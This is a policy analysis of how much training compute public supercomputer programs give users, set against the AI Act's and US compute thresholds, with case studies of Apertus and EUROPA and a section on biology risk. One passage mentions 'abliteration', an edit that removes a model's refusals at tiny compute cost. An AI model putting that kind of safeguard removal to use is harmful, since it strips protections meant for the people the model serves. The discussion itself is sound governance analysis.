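A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-class chips would just reach the 2023 US order's reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second. About 44,000 B200s would be enough to reach it. Even the smallest planned gigafactory, with 75,000 chips, would be well above the threshold if it used B200s.

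The 40% assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports 403 to 530 trillion operations per second on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona, which is 40% to 53% of an H100's peak if the figures are per chip. *EngGPT2*'s training reached only 8% to 21% of peak in its main stages, on chips with about a third of the H100's peak speed. Its 250,000 chip-hours produced 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixth of what the standard assumptions predict. The estimates here are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for users of older public machines.

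### What one user can get

A public supercomputer has hundreds of users, so the limits on each project matter more than the size of the machine. *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC, lists the European limits. In the United States, the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* gives the maximum request for one of the department's competitions for supercomputer time.

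| Allocation | Maximum per project | Approximate FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 7 × 10^21 | 0.07% |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | 7 × 10^22 | 0.7% |
| EuroHPC Regular, on JUPITER | 220,000 node-hours | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| US Energy Department, on Frontier | 2 million node-hours | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
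| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | 3 million node-hours | Up to 1.7 × 10^25 | Up to 170% |

The European figures assume H100-class chips, with four to a node. The Frontier figure uses the lower speed of its AMD chips.

Only the Extreme Scale route could take a single project past the EU threshold, and probably only in theory. The project would need all 3 million node-hours on nodes as fast as JUPITER's. On Leonardo's older chips, the same allocation would yield about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The JUPITER time offered in the Czech center's list totaled 527,040 node-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

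A developer could also combine allocations. Three full Large Scale awards spent on the same model would pass 10^25, but reaching 10^26 would take 29. EuroHPC limits hours so that many users can share its machines, and its published limits don't mention the AI Act's threshold.

NAIRR's rules are looser. According to an early version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests had no defined upper limit. By September 2025, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), the pilot also offered small, capped start-up awards, while full-scale requests needed a three-page proposal. NAIRR's small capacity limits projects more than its rules do. Based on Nagar and Eaves's estimate of that capacity, the whole pilot would need about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP if it served only one project. The cloud company Voltage Park pledged a million H100-hours,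 according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), and spending all of them on one model would produce about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

South Korea's projects are even further below the country's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The government's spring 2026 allocation averaged about 54 chips per project, and a project that ran 54 H100-class chips continuously for a year would reach less than 1% of the threshold.

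### "Middle-range" machines

The EU's description of its AI factories seems to conflict with its compute threshold for systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), the July proposal for the gigafactories, stated that the most advanced factories would have up to 25,000 chips, "allowing only to develop middle-range AI models". The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), an October draft, kept the claim in slightly different words. Yet a training run on a machine of that size could pass the threshold in 12 days.

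Both can be true, because the AI Act's threshold dates from 2023 and has since fallen behind the frontier, while "middle-range" compares the factory with today's models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. If that pace has held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a frontier run of 10^25 operations then corresponds to one of nearly 2 × 10^27 now. A 25,000-chip factory would need more than five years for such a run, so "middle-range" is a fair description of what it can build.

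On the same trend, even the gigafactories would have trouble keeping up. A training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100-class chips well over a year, or the same number of B200s about eight months, and the largest runs will have grown further before the first site opens. The Commission's proposal was much more optimistic, suggesting that gigafactories could handle models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100-class chips seven years. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time would need less, but the Commission's example still looks more like promotion than a technical estimate.

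Gigafactories will nevertheless close the wide gap between the amount of compute that public programs subsidize and the amount that triggers regulation. The Council's draft defines them as facilities for the complete lifecycle of "very large AI models", including training. A customer who booked a quarter of a 100,000-chip site would have as much computing power as today's largest AI factory.

### Models trained on public machines

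Apertus, a language model from two Swiss technical universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center, seems to have come closer to 10^25 FLOP than any other openly documented public project. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Apertus* that training the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million GPU-hours on the public supercomputer Alps and 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the EU threshold. These figures imply that the chips ran at about 31% of their peak. At 47%, the same GPU-hours would have taken the run past 10^25 FLOP.

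The universities then kept training the 70-billion-parameter model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes adding images, audio and another 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this added about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and brought the total to roughly three-quarters of the 10^25 threshold, not counting later fine-tuning. One or two more updates of this size would keep the model below the threshold, but three or four might push it over.

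Other European models are much smaller. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes models of 9 and 32 billion parameters trained on several public supercomputers. The larger one would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as the first Apertus used. Domyn, an Italian company, used Leonardo to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, according to 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026). That is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

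#### EUROPA

Domyn's next model could be the first publicly subsidized model above the threshold. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a contest for a single project to train a model with computing capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. The prize was up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). A group led by Domyn won (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026) and will build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. According to 葉, the model will have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027.

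How much training that prize allows depends on how the Commission measures capacity. A 2.5% share is about 760 chips if capacity includes only the machines running in October 2025, and about 1,440 if it also includes JUPITER and the two other new machines. Those chips would perform between 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations in a year at the standard rate. At the 31% utilization that Apertus achieved, the range would be about 7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, and older chips would lower it further.

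The model's design matters too. The Commission encouraged "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If EUROPA used all 500 billion parameters for each token, it would reach 10^25 after 3.3 trillion tokens, far less text than Apertus used. If it used 50 billion per token, it could process 33 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25.

Domyn also has its own supercomputer and raised about $1.1 billion, mostly as debt, to expand it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* mentions earlier Domyn models with 263 and 355 billion parameters. If the consortium also uses private chips or starts from one of Domyn's existing models, that compute counts toward the EU total. EUROPA could therefore pass 10^25 even if its public allocation alone is too small, though it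 probably won't reach 10^26.

### What law applies above the line

In the EU, a public subsidy does not affect a model's classification. The AI Act has no revenue test, and a university or public body can be a provider. The Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a laboratory that trained a very large model for its own experiments might have no obligations under it. But the exclusion offers little help to projects that must release their models. EUROPA has to be openly available, and the Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market.

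The Act spares providers of free and open models some of the ordinary paperwork, but not if the model is classified as posing systemic risk. If EUROPA's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, its developers will take on the same class of duties as OpenAI and Google, unless they successfully contest the classification.

The Commission would then supervise a model that it had chosen, supplied with computing time and promoted as proof that Europe can compete. It can also change the threshold, and raising it to 10^26 would almost certainly release EUROPA from the heaviest duties. The Commission was considering an increase before it chose the winner, so the project wasn't the reason for the idea. Still, the decision would look more impartial if the Commission made it before anyone knew EUROPA's final training compute.

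Outside the EU, few subsidized models would subject their developers to heavy duties. A start-up would usually fall below California's revenue threshold, and New York exempts Empire AI. Empire AI's announced cluster of 288 chips would in any case take about 12 years to reach 10^26 operations, even if its chips ran as fast as B200s.

The 2023 US order required only "companies" to report on their models, but it required anyone with a large computing cluster to report the cluster. A university might therefore have had to report its cluster but not a model it trained there, though this gap never mattered in practice.

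#### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Few grant holders will train a large model from scratch. They are much more likely to download one and adapt it, so the rules for fine-tuning affect far more subsidized users than the thresholds do.

A developer that continues training its own model adds the new compute to the old. But under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is coincidentally almost exactly what EuroHPC's largest Large Scale allocation could deliver.

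The California Legislature's text has a similar effect for a different reason. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. On the most natural reading, a university that spent 10^22 operations adapting a company's model, itself trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would not be a frontier developer, even though the total for the finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

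This rule is sensible for ordinary uses. The Aloe project used 16 H100s for one stage of adapting its smaller health-care models, and at the standard rate those chips would need about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Requiring such a team to write a safety framework for somebody else's model would achieve very little. But the rule also means that a subsidized user can work with a very capable model while staying far below the thresholds.

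### Whether staying below the line limits danger

A user who stays below a compute threshold today may still match the performance of a model that was above it a few years ago. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would be within reach of a maximum Large Scale allocation in a little over three years, and of a 10,000 chip-hour grant in about eight and a half years.

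The Large Scale allocation would be enough in two years if the halving time is five months, and in almost six years if it is 14 months. The estimate describes the field's best methods, which a university may not know or be allowed to use. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models like theirs still trail models whose makers publish only the weights. Public projects will probably lag behind the average trend, which would delay the problem but not prevent it.

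Developers also have quicker ways around the threshold. Ansari cites research identifying four: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging a trained model, and using more computation when the model answers. A grant holder could use any of them. Removing safeguards from an existing model can take even less compute. *Thomson* lists a trial of "abliteration", which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. The trial used eight B200s for 15 minutes, or two chip-hours, and no allocation limit could plausibly prevent use that small.

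Biology is the most serious case because even small models may be dangerous. The US order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations is about 70,000 chip-hours at the standard rate, slightly above EuroHPC's Fast Lane limit and about 3% of the Large Scale maximum. The protein model ESM3, at about 10^24, would also have fitted easily into a single Large Scale award, and no threshold now in force is that low.

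*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU could still apply its systemic-risk rules to ESM3. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The argument is weakest on whether a protein model counts as general-purpose, which it must for the rules to apply.

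The public programs could catch such a project earlier, since applicants must describe their work before they get computing time. However, EuroHPC's listed criteria for Large Scale access are innovation and impact, and its science route adds excellence and the quality of the plan. Neither list mentions safety or misuse. Asking applicants a few questions about biological data, and having experts review the applications of those who answer yes, would cover projects that fall below every general compute threshold in force today.
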